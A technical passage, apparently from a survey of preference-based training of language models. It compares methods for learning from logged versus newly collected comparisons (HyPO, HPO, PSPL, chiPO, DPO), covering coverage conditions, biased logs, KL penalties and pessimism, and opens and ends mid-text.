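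Choosing pairs carefully does little about this. If a system draws sixteen responses per prompt and submits the most informative pair, a one-in-a-million response appears among the sixteen about once in 62,500 prompts. That is eight times as often as in a pair of random samples, but still too rare to help with a typical labelling budget. XPO escapes the limit only in theory, where the learner can pick a policy that favours a response nobody has drawn. In practice, somebody has to find that response, which takes about a million draws if the only way is to sample from the reference model. Drawing a response costs much less than labelling a pair, so a method can still be useful if it reduces the number of labels but not the amount of computation.

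The limit is less severe when good responses are combinations of familiar parts. Suppose the best response has three independent traits, each of which appears in 1% of samples and adds to the score. All three appear together in one sample in a million, but about 2% of pairs differ in any given trait, so 10,000 comparisons include about 200 such pairs for each trait. The learner can learn to favour each trait separately, and the combination then becomes common without a deliberate search. If a trait helps only when the other two are present, these comparisons provide no such guidance, and the learner again depends on the one sample in a million that has all three.

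## The case for combining a log with new comparisons

A log can contain responses that the learner's own policy would almost never produce, because other people or other models wrote them. Even if the policy would produce the best response only once in a million samples, the log may already include it. The learner can also use the log to compare common topics without collecting new data. The news site's log of 100 comparisons includes about 36 between football and politics, but only about two that involve chess. The log narrows the search and new data fill the gaps, so the site should use its new comparisons for chess.

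Some combinations need only new responses, while others also need new labels.

### A log with unlabelled samples

DPO on a fixed log can shift probability to responses that the log never tested, because its loss never evaluates them. HyPO, the method that Song and colleagues built to prevent this, minimises

(DPO loss on logged pairs) + λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets the strength of the extra penalty. In each training step, the learner computes the DPO loss on a batch of logged pairs. It then samples responses from its current policy and computes log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] for each. If the policy gives a response more often than the reference model does, this number is positive, and the update lowers the response's probability in proportion. Nobody has to judge these samples. In the earlier example with three responses, this penalty would soon lower the 9.5% probability that DPO gave to the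 untested one, just as the penalty in RLHF does.

In 2024, Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO. Its final KL divergence from the reference model was 49, compared with 69 for DPO. HyPO penalises KL directly, so the win rate is better evidence than the lower KL. HyPO's win rate was still below the published figure for PPO, although HyPO needs neither a reward model nor the second network that PPO uses to predict scores.

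They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the model scored 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO, so the extra penalty prevented the drop but brought no improvement. On AlpacaEval 2, HyPO had a length-corrected win rate of 30.7%, higher than DPO's 28.4% and the starting model's 26.0%.

Like PPO with a fixed reward model, HyPO adds no information about preferences, so we need new labels to find out whether chess's two logged wins on the news site were luck.

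### Mixing logged and newly labelled pairs

The simplest combination trains DPO on equal numbers of logged and new pairs. Li and Khashabi (2025) compared this with other methods in *SIMPLEMIX*, using the same number of training pairs for each. The logged responses came from a pool of other models, including GPT-4. The new ones all came from the model before preference training, not from the policy as it changed, and a reward model labelled them. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two 8-billion-parameter models.

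| Training | Tulu 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| DPO, logged pairs | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| DPO, new pairs | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| HyPO, logged pairs and unlabelled samples | 18.1% | 27.9% |
| DPO, half logged and half new pairs | 20.6% | 29.4% |

Logged and new comparisons seem to have different strengths. With Llama, new pairs gave higher win rates than logged pairs in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0 points), but rates about 3 points lower in creative writing and personal recommendations. An equal mixture of the two beat the other proportions that Li and Khashabi tried.

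The log seems to have helped largely because it contained good responses that the model would seldom have written. Keeping only the best 40% of the log, as scored by the reward model, improved the mixture further. Variety alone does not seem to explain the benefit, because when Li and Khashabi made the model's own samples more varied, by raising the randomness of sampling or by asking for a different answer, the responses were poorer and results got worse. A log of the model's own old outputs might therefore help much less. Li and Khashabi also caution that they could not search all the training settings, which matters for a margin as small as the 1.5 points with Llama.

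### Exploring from where the log stops

A learner can also use the log to decide where to explore, as in HPO, a method proposed by Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*. HPO collects new labels and pushes the policy towards responses it has not tried. HyPO has the same full name but works differently, using new samples without labels to keep the policy near the reference model.

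HPO extends XPO, the optimistic form of on-policy DPO, by mixing logged pairs into its training data. In each round, the learner draws γ random pairs from the log, combines them with all the newly labelled pairs so far, and updates the policy with XPO's loss. With γ = 0, HPO is the same as XPO. If γ is too large, the log dominates and the learner explores too little.

Bose and colleagues analyse the case in which scores are linear in d known features. With n comparisons from either source alone, they prove that the suboptimality in the worst case is at least of order

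√(d²/n)

With a log and T new comparisons, HPO's suboptimality is at most of order

√(d · d_hyb/T)

where d_hyb is the number of directions in feature space that the log hardly tests. If d = 100, d_hyb = 10 and the target error is 0.1, the first formula gives 1,000,000 comparisons and the second gives 100,000 new ones. The log does not need to contain any of the best policy's responses, since a comparison of two poor responses still provides information about the features they share with good ones.

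The gain is less certain than these figures suggest. The HPO bound also has a factor of Re^(2R) that is absent from the lower bounds, where R is the range of the scores. This factor is about 7 for R = 1 and 110,000 for R = 5. The bound does not depend on the length of the log, although drawing the same 50 pairs a thousand times provides only 50 answers. The result is therefore plausible only for logs that are reasonably long compared with the new data.

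In a simulation with 500 responses and 100 features, HPO started with a log of 500 pairs from the reference model. At the same total number of comparisons, it had a smaller shortfall than methods that used only a log or only new data. The simulation favored HPO because the same scores generated both the logged and the new preferences.

The log can also consist of demonstrations instead of comparisons. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses a learner that imitates an expert and then collects preferences. Its regret while collecting preferences grows at most like √T and approaches zero as the number of demonstrations increases.

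### Splitting a labelling budget

Suppose preferences between two answers depend on formality and humour. The reference model's answers vary in formality but are rarely funny, so of every 100 logged pairs, 98 differ only in formality and 2 only in humour. For evenly matched answers, N comparisons give an estimate of the score difference with a standard error of about 2/√N. The developers can collect 1,000 labels. They use some of them to build a log of pairs from the reference model, and the rest to label new pairs that differ only in humour.

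| Logged pairs | New pairs | Error for formality | Error for humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 510 | 490 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

The first 100 new pairs reduce the error for humour by more than half but hardly affect the error for formality. The best split is roughly even, because it tests each trait about 500 times.

But a developer who chose all 1,000 pairs deliberately, 500 for each trait, would do equally well without a log. The log has no advantage here if logged and new labels cost the same, but it has usually been paid for already. With an old log of 10,000 pairs, the developer could use all 1,000 new labels for humour, and the errors would be 0.02 for formality and 0.06 for humour.

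*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) studies this strategy for logs with a few poorly tested features. It proves that one chosen comparison can be worth up to d logged ones, where d is the number of features. In the example the ratio is even higher, because only one logged pair in 50 tests humour. The paper's experiments used synthetic data and Reddit summaries. Starting from 20% of the data, adding 500 chosen comparisons gave a shortfall about 58% smaller than adding 500 random ones.

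### Allowing for the rater's competence

So far, the logged labels have been as trustworthy as the new ones. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, drop this assumption. Their method, PSPL (Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning), treats the log as the work of a rater who may be careless or misinformed. The rater compares two trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and prefers the first with probability

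σ(κ (φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂))·ϑ)

Here φ(τ) lists the features of trajectory τ, and κ measures how deliberate the rater is. At κ = 0, the rater chooses at random. The weights ϑ represent how much the rater thinks each feature matters, and each differs from the true weight by a random error with standard deviation ρ. More answers average out carelessness, but they don't reduce ρ, so they only give a more precise estimate of the rater's mistaken weights.

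PSPL starts with a broad probability distribution over the true weights and the rules of the environment, and updates it with the log. In each round that follows, it

1. draws two complete guesses about the weights and the environment from this distribution,
2. computes the best policy for each guess,
3. runs each policy once and asks which trajectory is better, and
4. updates the distribution.

At the end, the method returns the best policy for the most probable weights and environment. Bad trajectories during learning don't count against it. Exact updates are usually intractable, so the practical version repeatedly refits the model with random weights on the comparisons and uses each fit as a guess.

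For S states, A actions, H steps and T new comparisons, Agnihotri and colleagues give a bound on the suboptimality of order

√(δ S²AH³/T), where δ ≈ exp(−n(1 − g)³/4)

leaving out logarithms. The log has n comparisons, and g bounds the probability that the rater prefers the worse trajectory. With n = 20, the log multiplies the bound by about 0.16 if g = 0.1 and by about 0.42 if g = 0.3, so a better rater makes the same log more valuable.

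The exponential rate is hard to believe for logs in general. With 10,000 states, two actions, ten steps and 200 logged comparisons from a nearly perfect rater, the full formula gives a suboptimality below 0.0001 after a single new comparison. Such a log contains at most 4,000 visits to states, so most of the states never appear in it. The theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of the effects than their size.

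PSPL started with 1,000 logged comparisons in each of two standard test problems: RiverSwim, where the largest reward lies upstream, and MountainCar, where a weak car has to build up momentum. It had lower regret than two earlier methods. One did not use the log, so the comparison with the other, Dueling Posterior Sampling, is more informative. In image generation, PSPL started from 50,000 human preferences and again beat Dueling Posterior Sampling. However, the new preferences and the measure of final quality both came from the same automatic score, so the experiment does not show how well PSPL works with new human judgements.

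PSPL needs values for κ and ρ. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest estimating κ from the log, but they acknowledge that ρ cannot really be estimated, since the log reflects only one draw of the rater's errors. In their tests, PSPL performed worse with wrong values but still beat the earlier methods. A harder problem arises if the same misinformed person also answers the new questions. PSPL uses one set of weights ϑ for both kinds of answer, so the new comparisons would repeat the old mistake.

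An earlier bandit version of the method shows why it is better to learn about rare options from new data. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses numerical scores as the new feedback. Its bound on the number of logged comparisons needed to identify the best option without new feedback is proportional to 1/μ_min², where μ_min is the rarest option's share of the log. On the news site, where chess has a 1% share, the bound exceeds 100,000 comparisons for a 10% chance of failure.

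### When a biased log costs more than it saves

Tastes also change. Suppose the news site has 900 comparisons of science with politics from last year and 100 from this week, and last year's visitors preferred science b percentage points more often than today's do. Pooling all 1,000 overestimates today's preference for science by 0.9b percentage points on average, because 90% of the comparisons come from the log. The next table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in estimating today's win rate, assuming that rate is near 50%, and the number of new comparisons that would give the same accuracy on their own.

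| Bias b | Typical error of the pooled estimate | Equivalent new comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1.6 points | 1,000 |
| 3 points | 3.1 points | 255 |
| 5 points | 4.8 points | 110 |
| 8 points | 7.4 points | 46 |
| 15 points | 13.6 points | 14 |

This week's 100 comparisons alone have a typical error of 5 points. With a bias of 8 points, adding the log is like throwing away 54 of them. Pooling helps only if

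b² < 0.25 (1/n_log + 1/n_new)

with b written as a fraction. Here the limit is 5.3 points. A log of a million comparisons would leave it at 5.0, but 1,000 new comparisons would lower it to 2.3. As new data accumulate, the site should tolerate less bias in the old.

The right-hand side of this inequality is the variance of the difference between the two observed win rates, so harmful bias is hard to detect. A standard 5% significance test would detect a bias of 8 points only about a third of the time.

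Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove a more general limit for bandits with numerical rewards. Two situations can have identical logs favouring option 1, even though option 1 is still better in the first and option 2 has become slightly better in the second. A learner that saves effort in the first situation must try option 2 very rarely, so it can't discover its mistake in the second. Without some bound on the log's bias, no method can both benefit from a good log and match UCB, a standard online method, when the log is bad.

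If someone can supply a limit V on the bias, their algorithm computes two optimistic estimates for each option. One uses only new data, and the other pools the log and adds an allowance for bias. The algorithm uses the lower estimate, so it ignores the log when V is large. For an option that is worse than the best by Δ and has m logged samples, the log reduces regret by about

mΔ(1 − ω/Δ)² if ω < Δ, and by nothing otherwise

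where ω is V plus the amount by which the log overrates the option. Take m = 100 and Δ = 0.2. An accurate log saves about 20 if the learner knows it is accurate. If the learner can only rule out biases above 0.1, the same log saves 5, and at 0.2 it saves nothing. For comparison, the regret without a log is about 46 over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. Much of a log's value therefore depends on knowing how far to trust it.

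Sampling from a posterior, as PSPL does, doesn't protect a learner if the posterior is concentrated on the wrong values. *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several learners on a simulated bandit problem with numerical rewards. After a strongly biased start, a greedy learner and one that sampled from its posterior both did worse than a learner that weighed expected regret against the information each action would provide. When the starting estimates were accurate, UCB did best.

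## Does staying close to a reference model make pessimism unnecessary?

Most people who train models on preferences don't build confidence sets or subtract margins from their estimates. They rely on the KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference model, where the fitted scores should be accurate. If that is enough, pessimism is unnecessary, but the theoretical results seem to conflict. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak, while Wu and colleagues prove that a learner with a KL penalty can use its estimates without adjusting them for uncertainty.

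In overoptimization, a policy's true quality falls while its learned score keeps rising. Huang and colleagues conclude that much of this problem arises because existing methods make poor use of the log, rather than because the log lacks the necessary information.

### What the penalty charges for rare responses

Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that the reference model gives once in 100 million samples. The ratio π/π_ref for that response is a million. The move adds about 0.14 to the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio (13.8 here), and about 10,000 to the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself.

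With β = 0.1, the KL penalty therefore rises by only 0.014. If the reward model overrates the response by 2 points, the average fitted score rises by 0.02, so the move looks worthwhile. A chi-squared penalty with the same β would rise by about 1,000.

The ratio matters more than its logarithm because it limits how much the reward model's errors can grow. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the fitted scores on the log's responses, and let C₁(π) be the average of π/μ over the responses that π produces. This is a coverage coefficient that uses the average ratio instead of the largest. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

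average error on π's responses ≤ e √C₁(π)

On the news site, only the score for chess is wrong, and e is 0.5. The policy that shows chess 42% of the time has a C₁ of 17.9, so the bound is about 2.1, almost exactly the policy's actual error. That policy's KL divergence from the log is only 1.4.

A pessimistic learner could subtract e√C₁(π) from each policy's estimated score. It would need to know e, but for any positive β,

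e √C₁(π) ≤ β C₁(π) + e²/(4β)

The last term is the same for every policy, so subtracting βC₁(π) gives an estimate that exceeds the true score by at most e²/(4β). A chi-squared penalty performs this subtraction, and in this sense it is a form of pessimism. The KL penalty gives no similar bound, because the ratio can grow exponentially faster than its logarithm.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

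Huang and colleagues turn this idea into a training method, chi-squared preference optimization or χPO, by changing one line of DPO. Write z for π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). Where the DPO loss has β log z for each response, χPO has

β (z + log z)

The added z term produces the chi-squared penalty. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and then the scores can't be recovered from the policy. χPO also clips the difference between the winner's and the loser's terms to keep it within a plausible range of scores.

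If scores have a range of R, the best policy under this combined penalty gives no response more than 1 + R/β times its reference probability. Under a KL penalty alone, the limit is e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 11 and about 22,000.

The next table applies both penalties to the news site's fitted scores, including the wrong score of 5 for chess. The last column shows the average of the true scores, with no penalty subtracted.

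| Policy | Share of chess | Share of science | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 9% | 0.48 |
| KL, β = 1 | 42% | 19% | 0.60 |
| KL, β = 1.45 | 17% | 19% | 0.70 |
| χPO, β = 1 | 4% | 16% | 0.69 |
| χPO, β = 0.3 | 13% | 34% | 1.11 |

With the KL penalty, no β gives a better result than 0.70, because a β low enough to shift the policy towards science shifts it even more towards chess. With χPO, lowering β can improve the result by shifting the policy towards science before it shifts too far towards chess. However, χPO's pessimism lowers the result when the fitted scores are right. If the site had scored chess correctly, β = 1 would give an average of 1.03 with the KL penalty but only 0.71 with χPO.

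Under the Bradley-Terry model, χPO has a single-policy guarantee. Compared with any policy π, its shortfall in plain average score is at most of order

√(C₁(π)/n) + β C₁(π) + 1/(βn)

leaving out factors that depend on the range of the scores and the number of policies under consideration. The middle term is the cost of caution and the last is the remaining overoptimization. Setting β in proportion to 1/√(C₁(π)n) brings the total down to order √(C₁(π)/n). Since nobody knows C₁ for the best policy in advance, a practical choice is β proportional to 1/√n, which raises the bound to C₁(π)/√n. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from the data.

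Earlier pessimistic methods with this kind of guarantee needed linear scores or a search over a confidence set. χPO's guarantee also covers neural networks, if the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty and training finds the best fit to the log.

### An example in which DPO fails

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods on a problem with four responses. For example, the log might hold 1,000 comparisons between samples from the reference model. Half the time, the model gives a decent response, which scores 0.5. Almost all the rest of the time, it gives a poor one, which scores 0. Two other responses each appear once in 2,000 samples. The learner knows that one of these two scores 1 and the other 0, but not which.

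About 13% of the time, neither rare response appears in the log, so the learner has to guess. If it guesses wrong and β = 0.05, DPO's policy gives the worthless response 96% of the time. With the same wrong guess, χPO's policy gives that response only 0.5% of the time and the decent one 99% of the time.

DPO also cuts the probability of the decent response from 50% to 4%, even though that response was preferred to the poor one in the log. Several groups have found in practice that DPO can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. In this example, it does so because it extrapolates wrongly to a response outside the log, which takes probability away from every response in the log.

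A larger β protects DPO in this example, but the β it needs shrinks very slowly as the log grows. With a million comparisons, DPO fails for every β up to 0.036. At β = 0.036, if two equally common responses have scores that differ by 0.01, the policy picks the better one only 57% of the time. χPO can use a β of around 0.001 and almost always pick the better one. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that no choice of β gives DPO a comparable guarantee.

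The same problem undermines the theoretical case for a popular fix, which is to add a supervised fine-tuning loss to DPO. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* derives this fix from a pessimistic objective, but the derivation requires the set of allowed policies to be convex, meaning that a suitable blend of two allowed policies is also allowed. The set of policies that a fixed language model architecture can represent is not convex.

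### The evidence from summaries

Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the log | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
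| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

In the first row, a standard setup for DPO, the difference is within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. χPO also adds a second penalty at the same β, so each row compares a stronger restraint with a weaker one. It is fairer to compare each method's best result, and these are about equal.

The experiment therefore supports χPO more as protection against bad settings than as a way to get better summaries. That protection is useful because someone who has only a log may not find out that the settings were bad until after deployment. It is incomplete, though, since χPO's win rate at β = 0.05 still fell by 8 points between the second and fourth passes.

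### Plain estimates with a KL penalty

The greedy learner that Wu and colleagues studied online also has an offline version. It fits scores to the log by maximum likelihood, tilts the reference model towards high scores, and stops. With scores between 0 and 1 and a log sampled from the reference model, it reaches suboptimality ε in the KL-penalised objective with

n ≥ 6η e^(2η+1) log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons, where N is the number of score functions it considers and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The dependence on 1/ε is much better than the 1/ε² of χPO and other pessimistic methods for plain average score. For ε = 0.01, it is the difference between 100 and 10,000, before the other factors.

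The proof has two parts. The first shows that small errors in the scores cause very little suboptimality. Suboptimality equals β KL(π ‖ π*), and an error of Δ in a score shifts the log-odds by Δ/β. For small shifts, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so suboptimality is at most about β(Δ/β)² = ηΔ², where η = 1/β. Since Δ² shrinks like 1/n, suboptimality does too.

Second, as in the online case, every policy that could be best gives each response a probability within a factor of e^η of the reference model's, so the squared error on its responses is at most e^η times the squared error on the reference model's responses. Comparisons involve two responses, so the proof uses this factor twice. In effect, e^η is an all-policy coverage coefficient for the policies the learner might output, and the KL objective guarantees that it is finite.

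Finite can still mean enormous. The next table sets ε = 0.1 and leaves out the factor log(N/δ).

| β | Largest ratio, e^η | Comparisons in the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 18,000 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 18 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 790 billion |

The news site's failure is consistent with this theorem. The site's fitted scores run from 0 to 5 with β = 1, which is equivalent to scores from 0 to 1 with β = 0.2. The guarantee would then apply only with millions of comparisons, and the site had 100.

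### Why both results can be true

Wu and colleagues measure success by the KL-penalised objective, whose best policy stays near the reference model. Huang and colleagues use the average score without the penalty. Under their measure, the KL penalty is only a tool, and to approach the best policy a learner has to weaken it as the log grows.

Weakening the penalty makes the greedy guarantee useless for the plain average score. Suppose we want to score within 0.1 of a policy whose largest probability ratio to the reference model is 100. To ensure that the penalty lowers the average score by no more than 0.1, we need β to be at most 0.1/ln 100, or about 0.022. The factor e^η is then at least 10²⁰, while the corresponding figure for χPO, C₁/ε², is at most 10,000.

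The right measure depends on why the developer uses a penalty. If the only reason is that the reward model is unreliable far from the reference model, closeness has no value in itself. The average score without the penalty is then the better measure, and the case for stronger protection holds. A developer who also values variety for its own sake has a reason to count the penalty in the objective, and if that penalty is strong, plain estimates are enough.

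### What pessimism still buys

Even for the penalised objective, pessimism can reduce the amount of data needed. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, work out how much data a learner needs in a simple case with S contexts and A unrelated actions. Their log records a numerical reward for each action instead of comparisons. The method subtracts a margin from each action's average reward, as in the pessimistic rules for fixed logs, and then tilts the reference model by the result. With C the single-policy coefficient of π*, its suboptimality is at most of order

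ηSAC/n if η² < n/(SAC), and √(SAC/n) otherwise

They prove lower bounds that match both formulas up to logarithmic factors, so no method can do much better in the worst case.

The rate changes from 1/n to 1/√n when the typical error in the scores, Δ, is about as large as β. An error smaller than β shifts the odds only slightly, and the loss is about ηΔ². A larger error can make the policy switch to the wrong action, and the loss is then about Δ. For example, with one context, ten actions, C = 10 and 10,000 logged rewards, the change comes at β = 0.1. Increasing the log to a million rewards reduces the bound from 0.1 to 0.001 if β = 0.1, but only to 0.01 if β = 0.01.

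Ji and colleagues' comparison with the greedy method shows that pessimism can give a much tighter bound. Apart from the number of contexts and actions, the greedy bound has the factor e^η where the pessimistic bound has C. When scores lie between 0 and 1, C never exceeds e^η and is often far smaller. On the news site with β = 0.1, the best policy shows science almost every time, so C is about 11. The true scores have a range of 2, so the exponential factor is e^20, or about 485 million.

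These are upper bounds, so greedy learning may do better than its bound, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. But some loss is unavoidable when the penalty is very weak, because the greedy policy then comes close to always choosing the option with the highest estimate. That rule fails in Rashidinejad and colleagues' examples no matter how long the log is.

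Pessimism does not make up for missing data either, since the lower bound from Kim and colleagues applies to any method that uses only the log.

Ties between actions make the KL-penalised problem different from the unpenalised one, even when the penalty is very weak. Suppose the reference model chooses uniformly among nine actions, and three of them are tied for best. If the goal is to maximise the average score alone, a policy that always picks the same one of the three is optimal, and its coefficient is 9. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy approaches an even split among the three as the penalty weakens, so its coefficient approaches 3. Ji and colleagues use ties like these to show that the factor A in the weak-penalty bound is necessary. Earlier lower bounds, which were built from problems with a single best action, lacked this factor.

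The results above all concern single decisions. For problems with many steps and random transitions, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) shows that pessimism can improve the known dependence on η. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) leaves open whether a learner needs pessimism in this setting when the penalty is strong.

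### Closeness measured the other way round

"Staying close" can also mean a low KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages the log-ratio over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. Some fine-tuning methods use this forward KL penalty, openly or in effect. It punishes a policy for dropping responses that the reference model gives, but hardly at all for adding new ones. Under it the best policy is

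π*(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the reference model gives one response once in 100 million times, that response scores 1, and all others score 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy gives the rare response 90% of the time under the forward penalty, but only 0.02% of the time under the usual penalty. The forward penalty has no counterpart to the e^η limit on the ratio, so the greedy proof does not carry over.

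Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that pessimism still gives the fast 1/ε rate with a forward-KL penalty. For S contexts and A actions, again with logged rewards, their method needs at most on the order of ηC²SA/ε samples. Their lower bound is ηSA/ε, which matches in ε but lacks the coverage factor C², so the role of coverage remains uncertain. As with the usual penalty, the slow 1/ε² rate returns when the penalty is weak.

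### When preferences run in cycles

With general preferences, there may be no scores to be pessimistic about. The usual target is then the von Neumann winner, which plays each option a third of the time in rock-paper-scissors. A learner whose log contains only rock and paper can learn that paper beats rock, but if it therefore always plays paper, it will lose every time to scissors.

That log fails to cover the best policy, so its failure is no surprise. But a slightly different game shows that covering the best policy may not be enough either. Let rock and paper be evenly matched, and suppose one of two sets of rules applies to scissors:

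- Scissors always beats paper and loses to rock 75% of the time.
- Scissors always beats rock and loses to paper 75% of the time.

Always playing rock is a best policy under the first rules, because no opponent beats it more than half the time. The same is true of always playing paper under the second rules. A log with equal parts rock and paper covers both policies well, with a coefficient of 2. But the log looks the same under either set of rules, however long it is. Whatever mixture the learner chooses, some opponent beats it at least 58% of the time under one of the two sets of rules.

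Huang and colleagues prove a general result of this kind by constructing two problems in which a best policy has a coefficient of at most 2, and showing that every learner does badly on at least one of them, however large the log is. This cannot happen under the Bradley-Terry model, where the learner only has to match a policy that the log covers, and an untested response does not make that policy any worse. With general preferences, a policy is good only if no opponent beats it, and the opponent may use a response that the log never tested.

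The log therefore has to represent well the pairs in which one response comes from the best policy and the other from any policy. This condition, called unilateral coverage, is stricter than single-policy coverage but weaker than covering every pair. If one of 100 responses beats all the others, a log can meet the condition with the 99 kinds of pair that include that response, out of 4,950 possible.

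Huang and colleagues extend χPO to this setting. The learner fits a model that predicts which of two responses will be preferred, then repeatedly samples an opponent from its current policy, scores responses by their estimated chance of beating that opponent, and makes a χPO update. The comparisons stay fixed, and the updates also use unlabelled samples from the reference model. The method does well if, for every policy, the log covers some opponent that is nearly as strong against that policy as the strongest one. In the game above, scissors is the strongest opponent and the log covers nothing nearly as strong, so any method would fail there, including this one.

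### What KL penalties change against an opponent

Staying close to the reference model helps more if the objective penalises the opponent too. In a KL-penalised game, both players lose points for straying from the reference model. If the reference model never plays scissors, the opponent can't either. If it plays scissors once in a million rounds, then with β = 1 the strongest opponent plays it at most 2.7 times in a million. With β = 0.05, the limit rises to e^20 times the reference probability. That product is greater than 1, so it doesn't constrain the opponent.

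Wu and colleagues use this to prove that greedy learning works for general preferences when the log is sampled from the reference model, and that on the order of 1/ε comparisons are enough. Earlier guarantees for pessimistic methods required on the order of 1/ε². However, the constant is much larger than under the Bradley-Terry model because it contains e^(8η). For β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires about 950,000 comparisons instead of 1,200, again ignoring the logarithmic factor. For β = 0.1, e^(8η) is about 10³⁴ or more, so the guarantee requires far more comparisons than any log could contain.

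Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, remove the exponential factor by assuming coverage against every opponent. Their learner fits the payoffs by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the fitted game, with no margins. The remaining gap, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching strategy, is at most of order

(η + η³) C_uni / n

where C_uni is the coefficient for coverage against every opponent. For β = 0.1, η + η³ is 1,010.

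The proof works because one player's gain is the other's loss. If the fit overrates rock against paper by some amount, it underrates paper against rock by the same amount. In the comparison between the fitted and true equilibria, the errors from both players changing strategy at once therefore cancel exactly. This leaves only errors on pairs in which one player follows the true equilibrium, which are the pairs the coverage condition includes. The learned strategy's distance from equilibrium is at most 2η times the remaining error. The gap grows with the square of that distance, so it shrinks like 1/n.

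Computing the equilibrium exactly can be slow, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse self-play. Two copies of the policy play the fitted game, and each shifts towards responses that do well against the other while the penalty pulls it back towards the reference model. After T updates, this adds an error of order η/√T. Reducing that error to 0.01 with β = 0.1 would take around a million updates, ignoring constants, but no new labels.

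Nobody can check this kind of coverage in advance, because it depends on an equilibrium that the learner has yet to find. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) replaces it with a condition on the reference model, which the learner knows. The log has to cover cases in which one player behaves in any way while the others follow the reference model. The analysis also allows more than two players, whose interests may partly agree.

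With m players, the error still shrinks like 1/n, but the bound again includes an exponential factor, e^(ηm). For two players, this factor is 7.4 when β = 1 and about 485 million when β = 0.1. The result also assumes that the learner can compute a Nash equilibrium, in which the players act independently and none gains by changing strategy alone. This is often infeasible with many players. Chen and Zhang give a faster algorithm for finding a coarse correlated equilibrium, a looser target in which the players may coordinate through a shared signal and none gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. The bound for this algorithm shrinks only like 1/√n.

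## Decisions over many steps

Most of the results so far treat a recommendation or a response as a single decision. A fixed log is harder to use when the learner makes a sequence of H decisions. An early mistake can lead to states that the log doesn't contain, and when a judge compares whole sequences, the learner has to infer from one preference how much each action contributed.

Suppose a policy trained to imitate a log has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and never recovers from its first mistake because the states that follow are unfamiliar. If it earns one point per step until that mistake and none from then on, it loses on average about 2 of 20 points over 20 steps and about 7 of 40 over 40 steps. Doubling the horizon makes the loss almost four times as large. Data from the policy itself would include the states that follow a mistake, so the learner could learn to recover.

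Coverage also gets worse with length. Suppose the news site's old recommender chose between a serious and a lurid article with equal probability at each of 20 steps, and a new policy always chooses the serious one. For now, let the state be just the number of articles the visitor has read. The state-action coefficient is the largest ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's for a state and action at any one step, which here is 2. The trajectory coefficient is the largest such ratio for a complete sequence of states and actions, which here is 2²⁰, or about a million. A log of 10,000 visits contains about 5,000 serious articles at each step, but has only about a 1% chance of containing an all-serious visit. How much data the learner needs depends on which of these two coefficients matters.

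### Pessimism over whole trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended pessimism to comparisons of whole trajectories. In their setting, a trajectory's score can depend on its states and actions in any way, including their order, and a policy can take everything that has happened so far into account. Their method, FREEHAND, has three steps:

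1. Fit a score function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every score function whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of the best one.
3. For each policy, find the smallest lead over the logged trajectories, in average score, that any of these functions gives it. Choose the policy for which this smallest lead is largest.

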